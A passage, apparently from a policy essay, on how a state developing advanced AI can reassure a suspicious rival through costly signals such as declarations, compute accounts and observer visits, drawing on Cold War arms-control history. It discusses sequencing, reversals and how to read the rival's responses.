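A rival may accept a concession and ask for another. During the 1987 talks on intermediate-range missiles, Gorbachev agreed to scrap the SS-23, even though Moscow put its range below the limit under discussion, and many Soviet generals resented this for years. Further demands are weak evidence that a rival is hostile, because a friendly government also likes to get something for nothing. What the rival asks for is more informative. A rival that asks to see the logs behind a compute account is still trying to resolve its original worry, while one that asks for an end to unrelated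 sanctions is using that worry to bargain. Under Osgood's first rule, the sender would keep its existing measures in place and take no larger risk until it got something back.

The last failure is a reversal. Suppose the invented sender completes its package and then expels the observers, which a strategic sender is three times as likely to do as a benign one. The receiver's suspicion rises to about 37 per cent, higher than the 30 per cent it would have been if the sender had done nothing. Such damage can last for decades. In 1961 the Soviet Union ended an informal nuclear test moratorium of nearly three years with a huge series of explosions, and American officials were still citing this when Gorbachev announced his own moratorium in 1985.

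Reversing a measure can harm relations well beyond the subject of that measure. *How promise-breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade cooperation* found that accounts of broken promises made people consider the other country less trustworthy, whichever country it was. Their attitudes to trade also depended on what leaders said about military affairs and human rights. A sender can limit the damage by stating in advance when a measure will end. Gorbachev caused little outrage when he resumed nuclear testing in 1987, partly because he had said exactly what would lead him to resume.

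### In what order, and when to stop

The declaration should usually come first, because it provides a definite claim to check against an account or through observers. The account comes next, so that observers can test its figures during a short visit. Steps that expose secrets or cannot be undone, such as releasing a model's weights, should come last. But the early steps should not take too long, because the laboratory results suggest that gestures requiring almost no sacrifice from a strategic sender persuade few people.

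How much the sender must do depends on how much risk the receiver can tolerate. In the invented package, a receiver that can tolerate a 25 per cent chance of a strategic sender is satisfied once the account appears, although only barely if the measures overlap. Observers would then guard against a bad surprise. A receiver that can tolerate only a 10 per cent chance needs more than all three measures. The sender would need another independent measure with a ratio of about 1.8, or about 2.6 if the first three overlap completely.

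If no such measure exists on terms the sender can accept, it should stop adding new ones. The existing measures may still be useful, because the sender can only guess how much suspicion the receiver will tolerate, and they may have reduced it enough. Keeping up the yearly accounts and visits also avoids the harm that withdrawing them would do.

### Telling whether the rival is reassured

The sender has to judge the rival's response much as the rival judges the sender, by asking whether a still-suspicious government would have responded the same way.

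| Rival's response | Why a rival that is still suspicious might do it |
|---|---|
| It praises the measure | Praise costs nothing and may encourage further concessions |
| It sends experts to visit | They can gather intelligence |
| It publishes a similar account | It wants to look equally open, and has kept its military work elsewhere |
| It gives up secret access to power grids that supply data centres | It has other access that nobody has found |
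| It cancels preparations to sabotage AI projects | It has lost confidence in the plan, or run short of money |

The responses near the bottom are better evidence, because a frightened government would be reluctant to make them. They are also the hardest to observe. A sender may have to rely on its intelligence services, which will rarely be certain why a hacking group has become inactive.

Criticism is just as ambiguous, because a government may be privately reassured and still complain to please its own public or its allies. Large bureaucracies also change their assessments slowly. Washington took almost a year to understand what the 1988 troop cuts meant, even though the evidence was unusually clear.

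A sender can guard against wishful thinking by writing down, before it acts, what it expects a reassured rival to do and by what date. CSET suggests testing costly signals in tabletop exercises and in talks with allies and competitors. A team playing the rival might point out that a planned announcement sounds like a threat, and the sender could then reword it before releasing it. An exercise with Chinese participants would be better, though they would have reasons to hide what reassures them.

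Continued peace is among the weakest evidence that reassurance has worked, though it is the most tempting. Mueller notes that China's leaders may have no interest in attacking American AI projects. They might be content to let the United States develop the technology first, steal or copy what they can, and then put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a powerful system built by a private company. If so, China would not attack whatever the United States did, and American officials could easily credit their own reassurance.
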